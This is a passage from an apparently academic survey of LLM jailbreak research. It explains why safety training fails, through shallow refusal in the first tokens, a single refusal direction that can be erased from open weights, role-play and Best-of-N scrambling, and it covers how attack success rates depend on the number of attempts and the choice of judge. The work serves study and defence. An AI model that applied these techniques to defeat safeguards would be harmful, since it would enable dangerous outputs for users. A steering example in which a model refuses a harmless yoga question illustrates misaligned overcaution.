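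A simple attack of the first kind tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeing phrase. The model tends to obey because the instruction itself is harmless, and training penalises ignoring such instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be unusual as a continuation in pretraining text. Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. It worked on 22% of them, but on only 6% when the required phrase was "Hello!". A list of rules banning the usual words of refusal worked on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but both comparisons fit this explanation.

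Wei's group uses Base64 as its main example of mismatched generalisation. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text. Wei's group concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem, since a larger model can follow instructions in more formats and safety training has to catch up with each one. Developers can catch up, though. The cipher attack that succeeded on half of requests to Qwen3-235B almost never worked on o1-mini.

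Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) sorted the known attacks by failure mode in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They put persona prompts, persuasion and many-shot attacks under competing objectives, and ciphers and rare languages under mismatched generalisation. Literary rewriting and long conversations probably also belong under mismatched generalisation, if safety training seldom includes them. Optimised suffixes fit neither category, so the taxonomy has a third, lack of adversarial robustness. It covers cases where a change that would mean nothing to a person flips the model's output, but it doesn't really explain why this happens.

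Other attacks are also hard to explain this way. An attacker can put text in a tool result that is forged to look like a turn in the conversation, or a user can falsely claim to be a locksmith. Both attacks work because the model can't check what it is told.

The two modes also overlap. Wei and colleagues use competing objectives to explain attacks that ask the model to begin its reply by agreeing, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify attacks that write the opening into the model's turn as mismatched generalisation. In both cases the model continues from the same words. Shida and colleagues present their combined attack on GPT-OSS-20B as evidence of mismatched generalisation, but its teaching format and expert persona also give the model a reason to be helpful. The labels are useful for inventing attacks, which is partly how Wei's group used them. Showing that they describe the mechanism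 would have required evidence from inside a model, and the group had no such access to GPT-4 or Claude.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also tested the base version of this model, which has had no safety training. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share that were harmful from 68.6% to 2.1%, so a model can evidently look safe just by learning to begin its answers with a refusal.

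They also compared the two versions' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. If *x* is the request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ its first token, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a harmful response is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first probability, while the second may stay close to where pretraining left it. An attacker who supplies the first token has only the second to deal with.

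This is why a forged agreeing opening should work, and it fits the SIJ ablation, in which removing the opening weakened the attack more than removing any other part. Qi's group tested the idea by writing the start of a harmful answer into the model's own turn. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens of the answer and 57.0% when given forty. GCG's suffixes exploit the same weakness indirectly. Changing the random sampling settings alone got harmful answers to 54.9% of requests, presumably because some samples happened not to start with a refusal.

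Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produces. A model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalizes what it would write there.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the unnatural examples themselves. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, often cut the answer off within its first 100 tokens, and followed it with a refusal. After further training on these and some ordinary requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful opening at most 4.5% of the time. GCG's success on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to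 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method, whose effect extends further into the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models.

Shallow training explains why the first words of a response matter so much, but not why a persuasive or encoded request gets a model to begin by agreeing when nobody has tampered with its opening words.

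### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, known as its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in these numbers in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's text. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a set of candidate directions, one for each layer and position, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. With *r* for this direction and *r̂* for the same direction scaled to length 1, they edited an activation *x* in two ways:

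$$x \leftarrow x + r \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \leftarrow x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

The first edit adds the direction, and the second erases the part of *x* that lies along it. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Anyone who has the weights can make the erasure permanent. This costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and lowers scores only slightly on most tests of ability.

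Arditi's group also found that one adversarial suffix, tested on the smallest Qwen model, reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Unfamiliar text alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which is a problem for classifying GCG as mismatched generalisation. The suffix also shifted the attention of certain components from the harmful instruction to itself. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

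Refusal probably depends on more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability, and finds a different direction for each. Steering along any of these directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but erasing one leaves other parts of refusal in place.

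### Recognising harm without refusing it

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who are not the SIJ team, separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template, just before the answer. In three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. Activations just before the answer grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

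To test whether the model uses this difference, the researchers gave it a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. Seeing harm would call for "Certainly", while refusing would call for "No". Shifting the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

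When they then ran jailbreaks, GCG suffixes and ready-made templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the models still registered the request as harmful. The models registered some persuasive prompts as harmless, which fits the idea that persuasion can change what the user seems to be asking for. Similarly, fine-tuning on harmful examples made the models begin to accept harmful requests but barely changed their harm signal.

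So a model can detect harm in prompts that it does not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model can also have information about harm partway through an answer without acting on it. When researchers inserted the assistant's role marker again mid-answer, activations at the marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones far better than activations at ordinary tokens did, and the separation grew as the answer went on.

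### Role-play and the lost signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined this gap in role-play attacks in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and placed both in four role-play frames. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% on the plain requests and from 0% to 10.4% with role-play.

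The average difference in activations between harmful requests and their twins served as the harm signal. If *r* is this difference in plain prompts and *δ* the difference under role-play, the share of the signal that survives is roughly

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

On AdvBench, when role-play had overcome a refusal, *ρ* in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the model still refused, *ρ* at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Role-play therefore weakened the signal a great deal even when it failed. The signal was weaker still when role-play succeeded, though this further drop was smaller.

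Editing the activations gave stronger evidence. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing signal back at the start of the assistant's turn, refusal returned to 100% in the best settings. They had chosen those settings using the same requests they tested on, but other edits held up on new requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of three attention heads with their output from a prompt without the fictional scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points. However, the edits often affected harmless requests too. Steering against the scenario raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

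One flaw in the main comparison is that, for every model except Gemma, only the plain prompts included a short system message. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the message is unlikely to explain all of it.

The parts of a role-play prompt also depended on each other. Adding the closing instructions to a fictional scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points on average, and then adding a persona raised it by another 12.4 points.

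### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) asked a more general question in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They treat a jailbreak as a gradual movement, in which the numbers representing a plain harmful prompt slide towards those representing its jailbroken version. A *refusal-escape direction* is a small change to the input that moves the model from refusing towards answering without changing how it represents the harm. Let *Y* be the direction, near the end of the network, that separates answering from refusing. The researchers trace *Y* back to the input *X* and remove the part that would alter the model's reading of harm:

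$$R_Y(X) = P_{U(X)^{\perp}}\big(J(X)^{*}\,Y\big)$$

Here *J* measures how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input, *U* contains the input directions that affect the reading of harm, and *P* is the projection that removes those directions. If refusal depended only on harm, nothing would remain after the projection.

Chen and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families against five attacks, including GCG, TAP and ReNeLLM. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when jailbroken. Nearly all of the measured shift from refusing to answering lay along refusal-escape directions. In many cases the model began complying within the first 5% of the path.

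The first of those results is weaker than it appears because the researchers had no independent measure of *U*. They instead used the single direction to which refusal was most sensitive at the original prompt. This makes the escape direction zero by construction until they pad the prompt with blank tokens to match the jailbreak's length. After padding, the input has many thousands of dimensions, so most movements in it would be nearly perpendicular to any one fixed direction anyway. A test using a separately measured harm signal would be more convincing.

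### Does a useful model have to be vulnerable?

A developer could end jailbreaks by making a model refuse everything, so the practical issue is how much vulnerability a useful model has to keep. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that some will always remain unless training removes a bad behaviour completely. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊:

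$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Safety training makes *α* small, but each sentence of a prompt also acts as evidence about which source is producing the text. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the bad source are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{-}(s_i \mid s_{<i})}{P_{+}(s_i \mid s_{<i})}$$

If the bad source starts with a probability *α* of one in a million and each sentence in the prompt doubles its odds, twenty sentences make it about as likely as the good source. A long enough prompt can overcome any *α* above zero, and many-shot jailbreaks look a lot like this.

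The proof assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the two sources stay distinguishable by some minimum amount per sentence, and that the prompt can be as long as needed. Wolf's group also gives a method for building the prompt, which worked on LLaMA models. The theorem covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block a long run of harmful sentences.

A theorem by Chen and colleagues involves usefulness more directly. Removing every escape direction across a region of harmful prompts would require the network's main layers to compute one exact function there, while good answers to ordinary prompts require a different one. The theorem assumes that these functions are analytic, which means that their values on any small patch determine their values throughout the connected region, so the same layers can't meet both requirements. This rules out only perfect removal,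 and the theorem sets no minimum strength for the remaining escape directions. For example, an S-shaped logistic curve is analytic and never reaches zero, yet it can stay within a millionth of zero over a long stretch and still rise to 1 elsewhere.

Safety measures can also make models refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against them, but the model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play frames. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked. Anthropic's later classifier for Fable 5 also blocks some harmless programming.

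But today's models could be much less vulnerable and still be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are both capable general-purpose models, yet Gemini gave unsafe answers to the same literary rewrites almost nine times as often. The deeper training by Qi's group cut the success rates of several attacks by more than two-thirds and lowered helpfulness by about two points. Suffixes computed on open models now seem to transfer poorly to the leading closed models. These results don't contradict the theorems, which are about whether a successful prompt exists, not how much work it takes to find one.

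Wei and colleagues also argued that a safeguard must be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that can't decode Base64 will pass an encoded request that the model can decode. One way to meet this condition is to use the model's own activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues used their harm signal to build a detector that needs no second model. On prompts that had already jailbroken the three models, it caught 91% to 100% of suffix attacks and 42% to 75% of persuasion attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasion attacks, though it did better than the detector on ready-made templates for one of the models. The detector missed the persuasive prompts that registered as harmless inside the model, so a developer would need other information to stop them.

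## How many attempts does a success rate count?

A model that refuses a request may answer it on the next try. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the attempt budget, the number of prompts or sampled answers an attack may use on each original request. With a budget of 100, an attack counts as successful on a request if any one attempt gets a harmful answer, even if the model refuses the other 99.

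### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 98% in 392. The same model can therefore look very resistant or very vulnerable to jailbreaks, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

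The formula can also be used to estimate the success rate per prompt from the overall rate. PAP, which rewrites requests with persuasion techniques, succeeded on 92% of requests to GPT-4 within 400 prompts. If all the prompts were independent and equally likely to work, this would take a success rate of only about 0.6% per prompt. At that rate, the first 120 prompts should have succeeded on 53% of the requests, but they succeeded on 88%. Some requests were evidently much easier to get through than others, and most of the later prompts were spent on the few hard ones.

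A newer model shows the same pattern under prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high. When the chance of success differs between targets, using the average in the formula always overstates the result, because attacks on the easy targets succeed early and further attempts on them add nothing.

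The formula also doesn't apply to attacks that revise the prompt after each refusal, such as PAIR, because later prompts may be better than the first. Even SQL Injection Jailbreak, which looks like a single-prompt attack, allowed up to seven rounds.

### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called generation exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the software picks tokens. One setting is temperature, which at 0 makes the software always pick the most likely token and at higher values gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Other settings limit the choice to the few most likely tokens.

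Huang's group sampled eight answers with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the attack counted as a success if a separate judge also rated that answer harmful. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, the suffix search. The group concluded that its attack, generation exploitation, was more effective.

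But GCG got only one attempt per request, a single reply sampled using the final suffix from a 500-step search. Chouldechova's group likens the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

Generation exploitation could still be the more practical attack. A GCG search runs the model many thousands of times to produce one final prompt, so GCG used more compute. The 58-point gap doesn't measure compute or the quality of a single attempt.

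### Why the average can stay flat

Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings themselves mattered by sampling 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every combination. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate, which counts a single answer per request, stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose clearly as the settings allowed more randomness.

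An invented example with ten requests shows how both can be true.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per answer, two easy requests | 100% | 60% |
| Chance per answer, eight hard requests | 0% | 10% |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| At-least-one-of-49 rate | 20% | 99.5% |

At the low temperature, the answers to a request barely vary, so 49 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. At the high temperature, attempts succeed less reliably on easy requests but have a small chance of succeeding on hard ones. The average success rate per attempt stays the same, but a request with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49.

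Chouldechova's group found this kind of shift in their own data. Success became less likely for many requests, while others moved from practically no chance to a slight one. (On the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so there the settings did make single answers less safe.)

### Asking the same thing again

If repetition alone can make so many requests succeed, a new attack that is allowed many attempts should have to outperform plain requests allowed the same number. A large comparison by Chu and colleagues did not require this, since it allowed each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but allowed each plain request only one.

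Chouldechova's group sent the 160 requests that Chu's group had published to Llama-2-7B-Chat unaltered, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers was judged a success. Of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu's group had tested on this model, the best scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the methods evidently had no clear advantage over sending the unaltered request repeatedly.

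The 83% figure probably overstates the danger of repetition. Chu's group had recorded a 31% success rate for plain requests to this model with only one attempt, partly because some of the requests are hardly harmful. For example, one is a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. A study of a related attack also found that repetition was much less effective against stronger models from 2024.

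### Best-of-N

Best-of-N repeats a request with small random changes to the prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program to scramble letters inside words, change capitalization, and alter some characters, while keeping the request readable. For each of 159 direct requests from HarmBench, the program sent newly altered versions until a judge marked an answer as harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. Because that many attempts give the judge many chances to err, the researchers checked every apparent success by hand.

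Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests (one of 159) on a single attempt. With Best-of-N, the rate was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The table compares three models. The plain-request figures are approximate because Hughes et al. report those results as ratios.

| Model | Plain request, 500 attempts | Best-of-N, 500 attempts | Best-of-N, 10,000 attempts | Successful prompt, sent again |
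|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 68% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | about 2.5% | 56% | 89% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% | 50% | 15% |

Altering the prompts raises the success rate well above what plain repetition achieves. This seems to be because the attempts are more varied, not because any particular scrambling is effective, since the researchers found no pattern that separated successful prompts from failures. The last column gives the average success rate when they sent each successful prompt another 100 times. Most of these prompts failed more often than they worked, so an attacker may not have a dependable jailbreak even for a request that counts as broken.

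A modest improvement in the prompt can make thousands of attempts unnecessary. Hughes and colleagues put 100 examples of compliance before each request, as in a many-shot jailbreak, with answers from three jailbroken models. These examples alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

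A success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply nearly 100% after 1,000 if every request were equally hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still withstood 22% of them after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described the slower growth fairly well:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

*N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. When fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts, the formula predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text requests.

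A team unconnected with PsychJail, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why such a law might arise. They give each request its own chance of success, *θ*, and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Averaging the chance of *N* straight failures over all requests gives, for large *N*,

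$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first factor doesn't change with *N*, so *α* sets the pace. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of unbroken requests. A low *α* means that many requests have a chance close to zero, and these slow the growth.

Feng's group used this to predict the result of 1,000 attempts from 100. Across three attacks, two target models and two judges, their average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which measures each request's success rate in the 100 attempts and puts it into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as *p*, had an average error of 12 points, mostly because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts.

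Which attack has the higher success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters in a request worked less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The random changes were ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

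Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate, and the success rate eventually climbs faster than a fixed power law would predict. The model also separates *N* variations of a prompt from *M* answers sampled for each. If variation *a* of request *b* has a chance *p*<sub>b,a</sub> of success per answer, then

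$$\text{ASR}_{N,M} = \Big\langle 1 - \big\langle (1-p_{b,a})^M \big\rangle_a^{\,N} \Big\rangle_b$$

where the angle brackets are averages over variations and over requests. Repeated answers to one prompt share whatever luck that prompt had, while a new variation gets a new draw.

Biroli fitted the model to results with up to 100 variations, and it predicted the results with 10,000. The tests covered five open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt instead of scrambling its letters. The earlier results give Biroli's model some support, since GPT-4o's success rate rose slightly faster than a power law and Hughes's forecasts were too low for language models that ended with high rates.

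*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a third account, in which the share of unbroken requests shrinks with repeated attempts, following a power law when the attack's influence on the model is weak and an exponential when it is strong. Biroli thinks the exponential part may come from using too few requests. When only a few remain unbroken, the curve depends on them, and the chance that any one request survives shrinks exponentially. The dispute matters most for forecasts well beyond 10,000 attempts.

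### How precise is a rate based on 50 requests?

Many jailbreak studies use only 50 base requests, especially on closed models, and another 50 could give a noticeably different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a measured rate *p̂* over *n* requests, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 30 of 50 requests succeed, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 46% to 74%.

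Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this interval for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. At a measured rate of 0% or 100%, the interval shrinks to nothing, as if 50 refusals proved that the model always refuses. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 runs between

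$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 50 requests, it gives the following ranges.

| Requests broken | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 46 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 47 | 94% | 84% to 98% |

The uncertainty ranges for PAP's success rates of 92% on GPT-4 and 94% on GPT-3.5 overlap almost entirely. PAP had no successes on Claude 2, but its true success rate there could still be as high as 7% with the same number of attempts.

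Extra attempts on the same requests don't make up for having few requests. Fifty requests with 400 prompts each make 20,000 prompts, but results for the same request tend to be correlated, and the prompts still cover only 50 goals. A study can compare two attacks more precisely by running both on the same requests and analysing the difference on each request, because neither attack then benefits from an easier set.

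Reporting only the best result adds an upward bias. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 HarmBench requests. They state their budget as ASR@25, meaning at least one success in up to 25 attempts. For each pair, they report the highest rate among up to four attacks. If four attacks each had a true rate of 60% and their errors were independent, the highest of the four measured rates would average about 67%. The real bias is probably smaller because the attacks share the same requests.

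### Which rate answers which question?

A casual user who gives up after one refusal succeeds at roughly the one-shot rate. So does an attacker who gets only one chance, such as someone who plants instructions in a web page that an agent will read once.

The at-least-one-of-*k* rate suits an attacker with a program that keeps trying. NIST concluded from its experiments on hijacking agents that repeated attempts may give more realistic results. Repetition raised the average success rate in those experiments from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Using this rate for jailbreaks assumes that the attacker can tell which answer is good and that the provider won't block an account that sends thousands of scrambled versions of the same harmful request. Discarding refusals is easy, but someone who needs instructions may not be able to tell a correct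 set from a plausible wrong one.

People who share jailbreaks online want one prompt that works for many requests, so the relevant figure for them is the success rate of the best single template on requests not used to choose it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the label "Top-1" both for this kind of rate and for at-least-one-of-*k*, and that many don't explain how they calculated theirs.

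A developer with millions of users has to care about very low one-shot success rates. If 1,000 test attempts all fail, the true rate could still be almost 0.4% by the Wilson interval, or nearly 4,000 successes per million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, then measuring how the highest probabilities grow as the test set gets larger. A set of 1,000 queries can then give a forecast for 100,000, though the forecast is sensitive to the choice of queries.

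Developers' own reports also differ in how many attempts they count. In a comparison of prompt-injection results from 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. Comparing rates for different numbers of attempts can hide a large difference. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a rate of 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one attempt and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

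## Who decides that an attack succeeded?

When Zhao and colleagues tested SQL Injection Jailbreak, they also measured success rates with no attack. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 87% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 55% when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The 32-point gap comes entirely from the scoring and is larger than the effect of many attacks.

On Llama-2-7B the two counts were 0.6% and 0.4%, because that model refused nearly everything in stock phrases. Judges mostly disagree about answers that fall between a flat refusal and full compliance. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers to GCG attacks on two Llama models. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but the 112 they split on included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successes.

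### Refusal phrases

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases takes almost no compute and always produces the same result for the same answer, but it can't separate real answers from evasions. For *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 answers. A phrase list misclassified 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% when GPT-4 was the judge.

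Phrase lists also miss successes, such as harmful instructions that come with an apology. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of persuasive prompts in which a phrase list detected no successes on any model, while another judge gave success rates of up to 43% on GPT models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answers could change a success rate by up to 30%, probably because a longer answer has more room for a phrase on the list. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while Zhao's group stopped at 256.

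### Trained classifiers

Mazeika's group made a classifier for HarmBench by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on GPT-4's verdicts. Over 15 rounds, they collected answers on which the two models' verdicts differed, added them to the training data and trained again. The final classifier matched human labels on 93% of the answers in the group's own set, compared with 88% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 70% for a phrase list.

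The classifier did less well on the 300 labelled examples in *JailbreakBench* (2024), where it agreed with experts 78% of the time, compared with 88% for a newer classifier, Llama Guard 2, and 56% for a phrase list. *JailbreakBench* uses a general model, Llama-3-70B, as its judge. This model did about as well as GPT-4, and because its weights are public, other researchers can repeat the scoring exactly. People who submit attacks or defences are not allowed to use this judge in their methods, since they could then tune them to its mistakes.

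Classifiers also differ in what they check. HarmBench's classifier checks whether an answer carries out a particular request, while Llama Guard checks for unsafe text. Wan's group ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers without the requests. The tool flagged 34 answers from Llama-3 that the annotator had not counted as successes. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons.

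### General models as judges

Many researchers prompt an ordinary chat model to grade the answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested three small open models as judges, along with HarmBench's classifier, on 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that people also labelled as successes, and recall is the share of human-labelled successes that the judge identified. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, is the success rate each judge would have reported for these answers.

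| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier had an advantage because Mazeika's group had built this set of answers to validate it. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their prompt, so their poor recall is weak evidence of how well a carefully prompted leading model would judge.

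The chat models were also easy to mislead. When Gao put a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer, they reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. But the classifier was vulnerable to computed suffixes. Gao used its open weights to run a short GCG search, and the resulting suffixes reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

Better instructions seem to help a model judge answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the methods need a general-purpose model, and all five used the same one. JADES did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the answers in one set and 95.2% in the other. It splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. A rubric with separate marks for refusal, detail and persuasiveness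 came second, and HarmBench's classifier third.

JailbreakBench's prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the harder set, which contained no refusals, only 65% of the attacks it labeled successful had succeeded. JADES's developers created one of the two sets, so their method and labels may share assumptions, but JADES also came first on the other set.

### People

Researchers usually test automated judges against human labels, but people don't always agree on those labels. Three experts agreed about 95% of the time for JailbreakBench, and Zhang and colleagues' three annotators gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. An annotator may also lack the knowledge to check an answer. The annotator in Wan's study could judge whether code would work but couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history was false.

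Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the consistency of both kinds of judge. Their annotator relabelled 124 answers after an interval and gave the same label 93% of the time. Their automated grader gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical prompts, even with its temperature set to 0. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, most of them from successful attacks. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

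### How judge errors shift a rate

Let α be the true success rate. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate, which is the same as recall) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). Real successes then add TPR × α to the reported rate, and failures add FPR × (1 − α), so on average

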